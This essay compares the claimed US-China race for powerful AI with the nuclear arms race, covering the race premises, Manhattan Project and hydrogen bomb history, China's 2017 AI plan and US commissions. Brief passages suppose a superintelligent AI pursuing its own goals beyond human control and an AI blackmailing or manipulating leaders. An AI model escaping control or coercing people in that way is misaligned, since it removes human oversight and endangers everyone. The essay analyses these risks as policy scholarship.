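# Great-power competition as a driver of rapid AI development, and the comparison with the race for nuclear weapons

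## What the AI race claim says, and why it is compared with the bomb

The AI race claim is the view that whichever country first builds the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) will gain lasting power over the rest, so no state can risk coming second. It mostly concerns the United States and China, which lead in the technology. People who hold the view often compare the contest with the race for nuclear weapons, as do many who reject it. The nuclear race began during the Second World War, when Allied scientists feared a German atomic bomb.

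The claim has influence in Washington. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire human-level AI, a reference to the wartime effort that built the American bomb. President Donald Trump said in 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes both statements and warns against acting on them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in a popular 2024 essay, imagining AI that would "provide a decisive and overwhelming military advantage". Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* quotes this line unsympathetically.

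### The premises

The claim rests on four premises: a decisive capability is within reach, the first country to reach it can stop others from reaching it, the rival is trying to get there, and speed determines who wins. All four have to hold. For example, if the runner-up could catch up within months and nothing irreversible happened in the meantime, coming second would be bearable.

"Decisive" has a fairly exact meaning here. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. An AI that could locate and destroy every submarine and mobile missile launcher an enemy owns, for instance, might leave that enemy with no nuclear answer. Hopes and fears of this kind attach to two sorts of AI, neither of them a narrow tool like a chess engine. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, so that a single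 system could draft a contract, debug a program and plan an experiment. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human; Rendall and colleagues suggest it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs. (Since September 2026 the US administration has also written "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, so the phrase in a White House document may refer to an ordinary chatbot.)

The idea of sudden dominance comes from the step between AGI and superintelligence. AI systems that can do AI research would help build better successors, which would do the research even faster. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion, and it could widen a lead of a few months until nobody could close it. Rendall and colleagues think its early stages may already be visible in coding agents' work at AI companies.

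The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence would undo nuclear deterrence. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, he points out that North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. A country facing a perfect missile shield could smuggle warheads past it. A strike to disarm a nuclear power needs an enormous number of things to go right the first time, and nobody can rehearse it. This is a good argument against the fear of conquest, but it works less well against an AI that could brainwash or blackmail an enemy's leaders. Fearon admits he is "not sure what could be done" in that case.

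Whether the first country can keep the others out is a matter of degree. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a formal model of when two powers would agree to pause, expresses it as a "Winner's Advantage" that runs from 0, where finishing first brings no advantage over the loser, to 1, where the winner takes everything. The number depends on how hostile the two sides are, what spills over from the winner's success, and how quickly success becomes military power. The claim that "no state can afford to come second" therefore describes only the top end of the scale, and anyone who makes it should explain why the world belongs there. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place the world much lower because they expect the major powers to reach each milestone at nearly the same time. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan give one reason to expect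 this in *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay in AI Snake Oil. They argue that hundreds of thousands of people know how to build AI, most of them at private companies, and that secrets can't be kept among so many people.

Believing the premise about the rival can make it true. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, but it might become so if it concluded that the United States was. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, so the other responds in kind. Suppose the United States builds a huge data centre to defend its networks against hackers. China cannot tell whether the same machines will also be used to plan attacks, so it assumes the worst and builds its own. In her chapter for the collection, Sarah Kreps traces the repeated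 crises between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1962, over Berlin, Korea and Cuba, to this kind of uncertainty.

AI Snake Oil disputes that the date of invention matters much. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a country gains power from a general technology by spreading it through its factories, offices and government, which has historically taken decades. An intelligence explosion would weaken this argument, and they concede that they could be wrong about whether one is possible. The race claim also assumes that the winner will control what it has built. If a superintelligent system pursued its own goals, neither country would have won, and Rendall and colleagues regard this loss of control as the greatest danger of all.

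### The vocabulary of racing and of AI

In the strict sense, an arms race is two or more states building up weapons in response to each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear warheads. A technology race is a competition to reach a capability first, whether or not it is a weapon, such as the American and Soviet race to the Moon. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, finds that most scholars prefer the broader term "technology race" for AI because AI has uses across the whole economy, but they accept that such a race could include an arms race in military AI.

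The competitors are trying to build frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. Models soon lose this status. OpenAI's o3 was a frontier model in the spring of 2025, but by 2026 the company had moved on to GPT-6 Astra. A model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that a computer adjusts during training until the model's outputs are good. Some developers keep the weights secret, while others publish them so that anyone can download and run the model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1 in January 2025. A model released this way is called an open-weight model, and no government can recall its weights once they are published.

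Miles Brundage, in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues, attributes the past decade of AI progress to the discovery that feeding more data and computing power to large neural networks works better than writing human knowledge into a program by hand. Training compute, the total amount of calculation that goes into making a model, came to roughly 300 billion trillion arithmetic operations for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, are processors that do very many of these operations at once. Writers on AI policy often liken them to the enriched uranium and plutonium in a bomb, because chips are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones.

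### Two chronologies

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, found that uranium struck by neutrons seemed to turn into much lighter elements. The American Institute of Physics's *Nuclear Fission* places this result at the start of fission research. The United States tested the first bomb on 16 July 1945 and dropped two on Japan that August. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* lists the first tests by seven more countries: the Soviet Union on 29 August 1949, Britain on 3 October 1952, France on 13 February 1960, China on 16 October 1964, India on 18 May 1974, Pakistan on 28 May 1998 and North Korea on 9 October 2006. Governments concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 to stop the bomb from spreading. Israel has never publicly tested a weapon, but the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons* describes its arsenal as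 universally acknowledged by outsiders. It also says that South Africa built a few bombs and later dismantled them. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that nine states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) listed the same nine on 1 December.

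In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. In June 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The next month China's government adopted a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. OpenAI presented GPT-3 in May 2020. On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and on 30 November OpenAI released ChatGPT. GPT-4 followed on 14 March 2023. The congressional commission made its Manhattan Project recommendation in November 2024, DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and the White House published an action plan called *Winning the Race* that July. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appeared in 2026.

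The American monopoly on the bomb lasted a little over four years, so 1945 doesn't prove that the first country to build a technology can keep others from building it too. No date in the AI chronology is equivalent to 16 July 1945, when the United States tested the first atomic bomb.

### How scholars use the comparison

Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, studied how people use the nuclear analogy. She searched two citation databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language work that paired "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control" and "atoms for peace", and then followed up reference lists. She looked for works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear history, theory or institutions. She excluded those that barely engaged with a nuclear case, made no recommendations, or proposed only that existing law cover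 AI weapons, which left 43 works.

The analyses cover four problem areas. Some use the years around 1940 to study how scientists and governments handle a dangerous technology before it exists. Others deal with strategy between rivals. Hatz includes here "mutual assured AI malfunction", a proposal under which each power would sabotage a rival's bid for dominance. Many consider whether AI needs an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and most of these stress how badly that model fits. The newest group draws on the regulation of nuclear power stations for domestic safety rules, such as requiring developers to show in advance that certain risks stay below a set threshold.

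Her main finding is that the analogy can be useful even if the two cases are not closely alike. Deterrence theory provides concepts for describing a rivalry, including how it differs from the Cold War. Past failures provide warnings. The Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, collapsed partly because the Soviet government saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Differences can provide warnings too, as when a study of the IAEA shows why its inspections would not carry over to software. Bold plans are also easier to discuss now because statesmen once seriously discussed one like the Baruch Plan.

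This seems right, but only up to a point. Concepts and warnings drawn from the nuclear case can be useful even if AI and the bomb are a poor match, but forecasts depend on the two being similar. The argument that the first country to reach AGI will dominate, because the bomb made its first owner dominant, works only if the bomb did have that effect and AI shares the features that produced it. Hatz's method also favours people who find the comparison useful, since she left out works that discussed the analogy without working through a nuclear case. Her review is better evidence of what the analogy is used for than of whether the resulting advice is good.

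### Where AI differs from the bomb

Critics of the comparison usually begin by noting that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, while AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity. Vaynman and Volpe note that algorithms for managing supply chains can also coordinate swarms of armed drones. A government therefore cannot give up the dangerous uses by closing a few special factories. "Winning" also has no single meaning, since a country might lead in models but trail in using them.

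Private companies do most AI development, and the leading ones answer to investors and customers, whereas the Manhattan Project answered to the American government. Kreps warns that these companies' timetables and incentives can differ from those of the states they are supposedly racing for. Observers abroad could mistake a company's misjudged product launch for national policy.

AI is also harder to observe than nuclear weapons, though Kreps and colleagues disagree about how much harder. Kreps stresses that AI has no equivalent of counting missiles, because progress lies in datasets, private code and computing clusters. Vaynman and Volpe expect commercial breakthroughs to stay fairly visible, since companies profit from announcing them, and worry instead about military work hidden behind commercial work. Inspection is awkward either way, because an inspector with access to an advanced model's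 code and training data might learn a good deal about a country's economy and armed forces, whereas one in a nuclear power station learned little about its tanks and aircraft.

Critics on Hatz's list add that AI has had no Hiroshima, so governments have no shared picture of the danger. AI has also had no equivalent of the Trinity test of July 1945. The AI Snake Oil essay stresses that an explosion leaves no doubt that a bomb works, whereas no comparable event would show that a company had built AGI. It adds that the bomb's effect on world politics was immediate. When o3 came out, some well-known commentators called it AGI and others saw a marginal improvement. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that governments should stop treating AGI as a finishing line. But the lack of a test can also make a race worse, because a government that cannot tell how close its rival is may act on its fears. For this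 reason Kreps, alone among the contributors, would rather see AGI arrive quickly and in the open than after decades of guesswork.

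## How fear of a German and then a Soviet bomb drove the American programme

In 1939 nobody in Britain or the United States knew whether Germany was trying to build an atomic bomb, or how close it was to having one. German chemists had discovered fission, Germany had first-rate physicists, and Europe was about to go to war. Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who had moved to America, thought this was reason enough to act. He consulted two fellow Hungarians, Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner, and wrote a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might develop atomic bombs and suggesting that the United States start its own programme. Albert Einstein signed the letter on 2 August.

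Roosevelt received the letter in October and his officials set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium, but no crash programme followed. One reason for doubt was the belief that a bomb would need tons of uranium. But in 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a few kilograms would be enough if the uranium was highly enriched, meaning that it consisted mostly of the rare form that splits easily. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, describes what happened next in the National Museum of Nuclear Science and History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). The British government asked six physicists, known as the MAUD committee, to check the result. In July 1941 they reported that a bomb would take about twenty-five pounds of enriched uranium and perhaps two or three years, so it could be ready before the war ended. Winston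 Churchill decided to go ahead. That October Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, briefed Roosevelt on the British findings and got his approval to continue.

Fear had supplied a motive in 1939, but the large sums came only after physicists had shown that a bomb was practical. From 1942 the US Army ran the work as the Manhattan Project, under General Leslie Groves. It grew to more than 130,000 people and cost nearly $2 billion, or about $37 billion in 2025 money. Over 90 percent of the money went on building factories and producing uranium and plutonium, and the rest on the weapons themselves. The Americans were so afraid of losing time that they pursued every promising method of producing the material simultaneously. A country in less of a hurry would have tested the methods first and built a plant for the best one.

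### What Germany was doing

By the time Groves took charge in September 1942, Germany had dropped out of the race. Its army had decided early that year that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and had given up control of the research. A few months later Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg what he would need to build one. Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer concluded the scientists weren't serious. Holloway cites an estimate that about 1,000 people worked on the whole German project, less than 1% of the number on the Manhattan Project.

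Historians disagree about Heisenberg's part in this. Thomas Powers argues that he knew how little uranium a bomb needed and hid it from his government. Peierls, who had once been Heisenberg's assistant, thought he was just bad at arithmetic. Holloway also describes a position in between, that Heisenberg never worked out the amount because he wasn't eager to build a bomb. In 1945 the British held Heisenberg and his colleagues at Farm Hall, a country house, and secretly recorded them. When Heisenberg heard about Hiroshima, he at first refused to believe that the bomb was atomic, and he was then very unclear about how much material one would take. This is hard to reconcile with Powers's theory.

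The Allies took more than two years to find out that Germany was not racing them to build a bomb. Groves sent a team of soldiers and scientists, the Alsos mission, into Europe behind the advancing armies. In November 1944 they found German physicists' papers in Strasbourg, which showed that Germany was nowhere near building a bomb. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in a 1982 essay for The New York Review of Books that a "false fear" of Hitler's plans had spurred Roosevelt's decision. That is a little harsh on Roosevelt, because the fear became false only later, while the factories were being built. When he gave Bush his approval in October 1941, the German army had not yet given up on a bomb, and he had no way of knowing that it soon would.

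### Why the work went on

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos with the British team. He had joined to deter Hitler. *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005) quotes his later explanation that the Allies needed a bomb only to threaten retaliation, and that he never imagined using it, even against Germany. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls Groves remarking at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was writing forty years later and did not vouch for the exact words, but the story is easy to believe because Groves himself testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy from about two weeks after he took over the project.

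When Rotblat learned in late 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their bomb, he asked to leave the project. The security officers produced a thick file accusing him of spying. They conceded that the file was worthless, but forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds.

Rotblat asked himself why the others had stayed. The reason he heard most often was scientific curiosity. They wanted to know whether the calculations were right, and would leave the debate about using the bomb until after the test. Some believed that using the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. A few agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. In his view, most of his colleagues had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide how their work would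 be used.

Officials also had to consider the money already spent. In March 1945 James Byrnes, the director of war mobilisation, warned Roosevelt that spending was approaching $2 billion and that Congress would investigate relentlessly if the project failed. His warning is the clearest sign that sunk cost played a part, though probably a lesser one, since the ongoing war with Japan gave the government a reason to finish the bomb besides avoiding embarrassment.

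By May 1945, the Soviet Union was emerging as the next rival. On 31 May, three weeks after Germany surrendered, a committee met to advise the Secretary of War on atomic policy. Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, proposed pushing ahead with research and production "to make certain that we stay ahead", while trying to improve relations with Russia. According to the minutes, those present generally agreed. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) concludes that a project that began as a race with the Nazis "had taken on a larger momentum". Galison and Bernstein found virtually no scientist who had challenged the bomb's development before Germany's defeat. Szilárd was among those who objected afterwards. In July he and about seventy others signed a petition asking President Harry Truman to tell Japan the terms of surrender and give it a chance to accept them before he used the bomb. The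 petition never reached Truman.

Fear of Germany explains why the project began and why it grew so fast, but not the eight months of work between Strasbourg and Hiroshima. Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, judges that Truman dropped the bomb mainly to force Japan to surrender, and that his expectation that it would help him in dealing with Stalin confirmed the decision.

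### The reaction in Moscow

Soviet leaders had much better evidence of an American and British bomb project than the Allies ever had of a German one, but for years they did very little about it. A spy's copy of the MAUD report reached Moscow in October 1941, as the German army advanced on the city. Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trick to make the Soviet Union waste resources. The Independent quotes him telling an intelligence adviser, "If this is disinformation, I'll put you all in the cellar." In September 1942 Stalin signed an order to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov took charge of a small laboratory effort. As late as May 1945, Kurchatov and Beria were asking for only 400 more people. The whole project was then about the size of the German one, or smaller.

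On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that turned the Soviet bomb project into a crash programme under Beria. Stalin believed that the Americans had used the bomb partly against him, to deprive the Soviet Union of its gains in the Far East and to dictate the postwar settlement. In January 1946 he told Kurchatov to work on a "Russian scale" and spare no expense. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were involved, about 200,000 of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe. The country had lost 26 or 27 million people in the war and much of its European territory was in ruins, but it had a working bomb by August 1949.

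The war with Germany explains much, but not all, of the earlier neglect. While the Soviet Union was fighting for its capital, it could not spare much for a weapon that was three years away. But Germany had already surrendered when Beria and Kurchatov made their modest request in May 1945, and they had known about the American project for years. The Soviet Union had set up a laboratory in response to intelligence reports, but it built an industry for the bomb only after the United States, a country it distrusted, destroyed Hiroshima.

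### The hydrogen bomb

An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to heat deuterium and tritium, two forms of hydrogen, until their atoms fuse. Deuterium is cheap, and adding more of it makes a bigger explosion, so the only limit on the size of the weapon is what a ship or aircraft can carry. Teller had been promoting the idea since 1942, but there was no rush to build it. Between 1947 and 1949, only three senior physicists at Los Alamos worked on the "Super", as they called it, for a total of eleven months.

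The Soviet test changed this within weeks. James Webb, the second-ranking official at the State Department, warned the Cabinet that the United States was now in "a straight race", as Galison and Bernstein recount. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, called for an effort comparable to the one that had produced the first atomic bomb. The Berkeley physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez told Senator Brien McMahon, the most powerful man in Congress on atomic matters, that the Soviet Union might already be ahead. They had no direct evidence, but reasoned that the Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitsa was a leading expert on light elements, and that a country struggling to match America in ordinary atomic bombs had every incentive to try for a hydrogen bomb. Kapitsa had in fact fallen out with Beria and left the project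 years earlier, but Lawrence and Alvarez were right that a Soviet programme existed. A group that included the young physicist Andrei Sakharov had been working on a hydrogen bomb since 1948.

The Commission consulted its scientific advisers, eight of whom met on 29 and 30 October under J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos. The General Advisory Committee (1949) gave the Super a better than even chance of working within five years, but unanimously opposed an all-out effort to build it. In the same report, however, they recommended studying how to produce more uranium and plutonium, and doing more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield.

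Six of the eight wanted the United States to renounce the Super unconditionally. They wrote that it was good for little except killing civilians over a vast area and "might become a weapon of genocide". They thought America's large stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate if the Soviets built a Super and used it, and that an American programme would do nothing to deter a Soviet one. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, attached the condition that the United States invite all nations to pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought such a pledge could work even without inspectors, because other countries would very probably detect a test.

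The commissioners split three to two against the Super. Strauss tried to win over one of the opponents, the physicist Henry Smyth, with a set of written questions. Smyth agreed that the Soviets could build it and might try. Asked whether America could risk not having it, he answered "I don't know", and asked in return whether America could accept the international situation it had helped to create. On 23 November the Joint Chiefs of Staff advised that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon and the United States not to. A few weeks earlier, however, their chairman, Omar Bradley, had told the scientists that the weapon's chief value was "psychological".

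Truman decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950, in a seven-minute meeting. By Bundy's account he asked, "Can the Russians do it?" When everyone nodded, he said that in that case there was no choice. He had not read the analysis behind the recommendation. The nods were very weak grounds for going ahead, since a rival may be able to build a weapon without actually building it. Nobody in the room asked what the United States would lose by coming second, or whether the Soviet Union might agree to stop.

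The Americans exploded their first full hydrogen bomb on 1 November 1952, with a force of 10 million tons of TNT. The Soviet Union followed in August 1953 with an intermediate design that Sakharov called the "layer cake". Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, put its yield at almost half a million tons and note that an aircraft could drop it, but the design could not be scaled up without limit. In the spring of 1954 an American device reached 15 million tons, more than a thousand times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. A Soviet test in November 1955 showed that the Soviet Union could build such weapons too.

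### Whether restraint was possible

Bundy thinks that Truman chose correctly between his two options, building the hydrogen bomb quickly or renouncing it alone, but complains that nobody offered him a third. Fermi and Rabi's proposal could easily have become a ban on hydrogen bomb tests. Neither side could be sure that such a weapon worked without exploding one, which would have been impossible to hide. An American aircraft over the North Pacific had detected the Soviet atomic test of 1949 from its radioactive debris. A ban would therefore not have needed the intrusive inspection that the Soviet government had rejected in the talks on the Baruch Plan. It would also have allowed theoretical research to continue, so neither side would have had to start from nothing if the other broke its word. The ban had to come before the first test, but the idea never reached Truman.

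Bundy blames secrecy for much of this. George Kennan, the head of policy planning at the State Department, did not know how many atomic bombs his country had. Fermi and Rabi respected the rules and went home after the meeting, while the Super's supporters lobbied hard. Bundy also thinks Oppenheimer disliked those supporters so much that he took a position of total opposition, when he might have offered them more research alongside an approach to Moscow. Bundy does not claim that Stalin would have accepted a ban.

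Galison and Bernstein agree that Fermi and Rabi had offered a "middle way", but they don't guess what it would have achieved. They also find a gap in the argument. Fermi and Rabi thought atomic bombs were an adequate answer to a Soviet Super, but they never explained why America would still need its own Super if the Soviets built one, as their condition implied.

Sakharov, who later campaigned for human rights, thought that restraint would have failed. In a passage quoted in EncycloSearch's *Andrei Sakharov*, he argued that Soviet leaders would have seen an American renunciation as either "a clever feint" or "the manifestation of stupidity", and would have pressed on in both cases. He was equally dismissive of an agreement. Holloway also has doubts. Amok Dispatch's notice of his book on Stalin and the bomb cites Stalin's "malevolent and suspicious personality".

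Sakharov knew the Soviet programme from the inside, though in 1949 he was a 28-year-old junior physicist with no access to Stalin's thinking. His argument is very strong against the hope that America could lead by example, and Bundy concedes that neither Oppenheimer nor his ally James Conant ever gave solid reasons for that hope. The argument is weaker against a test ban, because Stalin would have had to test a bomb to exploit American restraint, and the test would have restarted the American programme. He might still have signed the ban, prepared in secret and then tested first, so the argument's force against a ban depends on how much that head start would have been worth.

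In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, Herbert York, a physicist who had directed a weapons laboratory, considered what would have happened if the United States had waited until the Soviet test of August 1953. He assumed that it would then have worked on a hydrogen bomb at the pace it actually kept after 1950. On that assumption, he estimated that it would have tested a full hydrogen bomb in April 1956, about five months after the Soviet Union, and would have had far more atomic bombs than the Soviet Union throughout. He put the odds of restraint succeeding at well below even, but thought the possible benefit was worth the small risk.

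Bundy finds this persuasive as a technical argument but not as a political one, because no president could have explained away an apparent Soviet breakthrough. He is probably right about the politics. Stalin would most likely have refused a ban or cheated on it, so it is hard to call this a lost chance for peace. But York's dates weaken the other side's argument more seriously. Teller had written that America's position would be "hopeless" if the Soviets got there first, but a five-month delay was not hopeless for a country with a large atomic arsenal. The Americans had been wrong about what Germany was doing, whereas in 1949 they guessed correctly that the Soviets were working on a hydrogen bomb, or soon would be, but greatly exaggerated the danger of coming second.

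### The growth of the stockpiles

In 1950 the United States had 369 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union had only a few. By 1962, according to Holloway, the United States had more than 27,000 and the Soviet Union about 3,300. The American stockpile peaked at just over 31,000 in 1967. The Soviet stockpile kept growing until the mid-1980s, when it reached roughly 40,000 by outside estimates.

The United States could have matched the Soviet arsenal with far fewer than 27,000 bombs. Fear of the Soviet Union still explains much of the growth, but the Americans feared its army as well as its bomb. In May 1949 a military committee reported that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union, which was an argument for having more bombs. The Korean War followed, and the defence budget tripled between 1950 and 1953. President Dwight Eisenhower thought this spending was damaging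 the economy, so he decided to rely on the threat of nuclear retaliation, which was cheaper than keeping huge conventional forces. By 1960 both countries' war plans put the enemy's nuclear forces among the most urgent targets, so each new missile site on one side gave the other side's planners a reason to ask for more warheads.

Rivalry between the armed services pushed the numbers up further. In October 1949, while the scientists were debating the Super, a committee of the House of Representatives heard thirty-six witnesses on the place of atomic weapons in American defence, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the hearings. Admirals used the hearings to attack the air force's reliance on long-range bombers. The navy later acquired its own nuclear force, with 144 submarine-launched missiles by 1962. The air force resented Oppenheimer's support for battlefield weapons and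 air defence, which competed with its bombers for money and plutonium. The services' self-interest is difficult to separate from fear of the enemy, because they also supplied the estimates of what the enemy had. For example, air force intelligence was behind the 1955 scare about a Soviet lead in bombers, and the air force stood to gain if America built more bombers to close the gap.

There is less evidence that industry drove the early decisions. The pressure for the hydrogen bomb came from scientists, a commissioner and a senator. Two members of the General Advisory Committee came from business, Oliver Buckley of Bell Laboratories and Hartley Rowe of the United Fruit Company, and both signed the statement that the bomb should never be built. By January 1961, when Eisenhower warned in his farewell address against the influence of a "military-industrial complex", building missiles and bombers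 had become a large, permanent business with many supporters in Congress. Industry's interests therefore better explain why production was hard to cut than why it started.

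## How fear of a rival shapes AI policy in Washington and Beijing

### AlphaGo and China's plan of 2017

Chinese officers paid close attention when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go in March 2016. Within three weeks of the last game, *China Military Science* published a summary of a workshop on what the match meant for military command. A program that could outplan a champion in a game of encirclement might also help plan a battle. Kania (2018), in *New Frontiers of Chinese Defense Innovation*, suggests that the match was a "Sputnik moment" for China, a reference to the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957.

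American defence policy worried Chinese strategists. In late 2014 Chuck Hagel, the Secretary of Defense, announced the "Third Offset", which many of them took as a plan to use AI to stay ahead of China and Russia. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* draws on 140 Chinese articles about military AI, mostly by people at military institutes, universities and companies. Chinese writers took very little interest in the subject until 2015, when their output began to climb. In 2016 the White House published two papers on AI, which many Chinese writers read as a sign that Washington was making AI a national strategy.

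Hu Xiaofeng of the Chinese army's National Defence University argued that a country could catch up in machinery by buying new equipment, and in computer networks by putting in the time, but that a war might not allow time to catch up in AI. "Once we can't catch up, we may never catch up," he wrote. Americans who want to race make much the same argument. Articles like Hu's are not official policy, and people who write about military AI tend to believe in it. Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned that rushing AI into the army could cause confusion and disorder, but few other writers agreed with them.

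In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The text, in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), describes AI as "a new focus of international competition" in which other leading countries are trying to seize the initiative. The State Council admitted that China lagged behind in many areas, including basic theory and high-end chips. It wanted China to keep pace with the best by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025 and be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Companies, universities and military units were to share their results, and the armed forces were to use AI in command decisions and equipment. The State Council also gave domestic reasons for the plan, hoping that AI would revive a slowing economy, help to care for an ageing population and keep society stable.

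The plan's best-known figures are targets for the size of the core AI industry, which was to be worth 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion (about $150 billion) by 2030. The chapter on funding gives no total for spending and leaves most of the investment to the market, with government funds for basic research and tax breaks for small companies. Local governments added their own schemes, such as a 13.8 billion yuan ($2.12 billion) AI park in Beijing. The central government chose a "national team" of companies to build shared platforms, with Baidu responsible for self-driving cars and Tencent for medical imaging.

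It is hard to say how much of this was due to AlphaGo. Quartz's *China got a wake-up call on AI* cites a New York Times report in which two unnamed professors who had advised the government said that the Go defeats had played a role. The defeat of the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017 can hardly have inspired the plan, since officials completed it only six weeks later. The earlier match against Lee is more likely to have influenced them. But *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) points out that China's big technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets. Fear of the United States probably hurried the state into a field where Chinese companies were already working.

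### Two commissions in Washington

Americans soon worried about China's ambitions too. In 2018 Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Its members included Safra Catz of Oracle, Andrew Jassy of Amazon and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. The commission's *Final Report*, published in 2021, warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade and that American technological predominance was under threat for the first time since the Second World War.

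The commissioners wanted the government to double its non-military spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. They also wanted the armed forces to be ready to use AI by 2025 and American chipmaking to stay at least two generations ahead of China's. According to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*, they called $40 billion a "modest down payment" and envisioned hundreds of billions to follow. Congress was more willing to fund chips than AI research. In 2022 it provided about $52 billion for the semiconductor industry, though the pandemic chip shortage influenced that decision as much as the commission did.

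*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* finds that Chinese strategists in those years admired the American lead and wrote mostly about catching up. Experts in Washington, meanwhile, were warning that China was about to win. Each side therefore cited the other country's strength as the reason for its own to spend more. Both may have been sincere, since a country can be behind and still be gaining, but an adviser who wants a bigger budget has little reason to play down the rival.

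The call for a Manhattan Project came from a different body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, whose *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) puts a programme to acquire AGI first among its ten key recommendations. The commissioners defined AGI as AI that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which comes close to superintelligence. Without naming a sum, they asked Congress to let the government sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to have the Secretary of Defense give AI supplies a "DX rating". This is the highest priority in American defence procurement, and it obliges a supplier to fill the government's order before anyone else's.

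All twelve commissioners voted for the report. One of them, Jacob Helberg, also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the armed forces. The commission wanted the United States to be the first to reach a single capability, a narrower aim than that of Schmidt's commission in 2021, which had wanted AI throughout the economy and the armed forces.

### DeepSeek R1 and *Winning the Race*

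The release of DeepSeek's R1 two months later seemed to confirm the commission's fears. On 27 January 2025, a week after the model came out, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had just called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, repeated the phrase on the Senate floor. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) sets Schumer's speech beside coverage by China's state news agency, Xinhua, which celebrated R1 as an "arrival out of nowhere" that had put China in the lead.

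Liu and Widder compared how officials and ordinary internet users in both countries reacted to the chips behind DeepSeek's R1 model. DeepSeek had used Nvidia's H800, a slower version of an American chip made for sale to China under the export rules. A U.S. House committee saw the model as evidence that the controls had loopholes and needed tightening, while Xinhua said it showed they had failed. On Reddit, people talked about Nvidia's share price. Engineers on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, cheered for DeepSeek but noted that it still depended on Nvidia's software. The engineers' view was the least dramatic of the four and probably the most useful, because they acknowledged both an achievement and a weakness.

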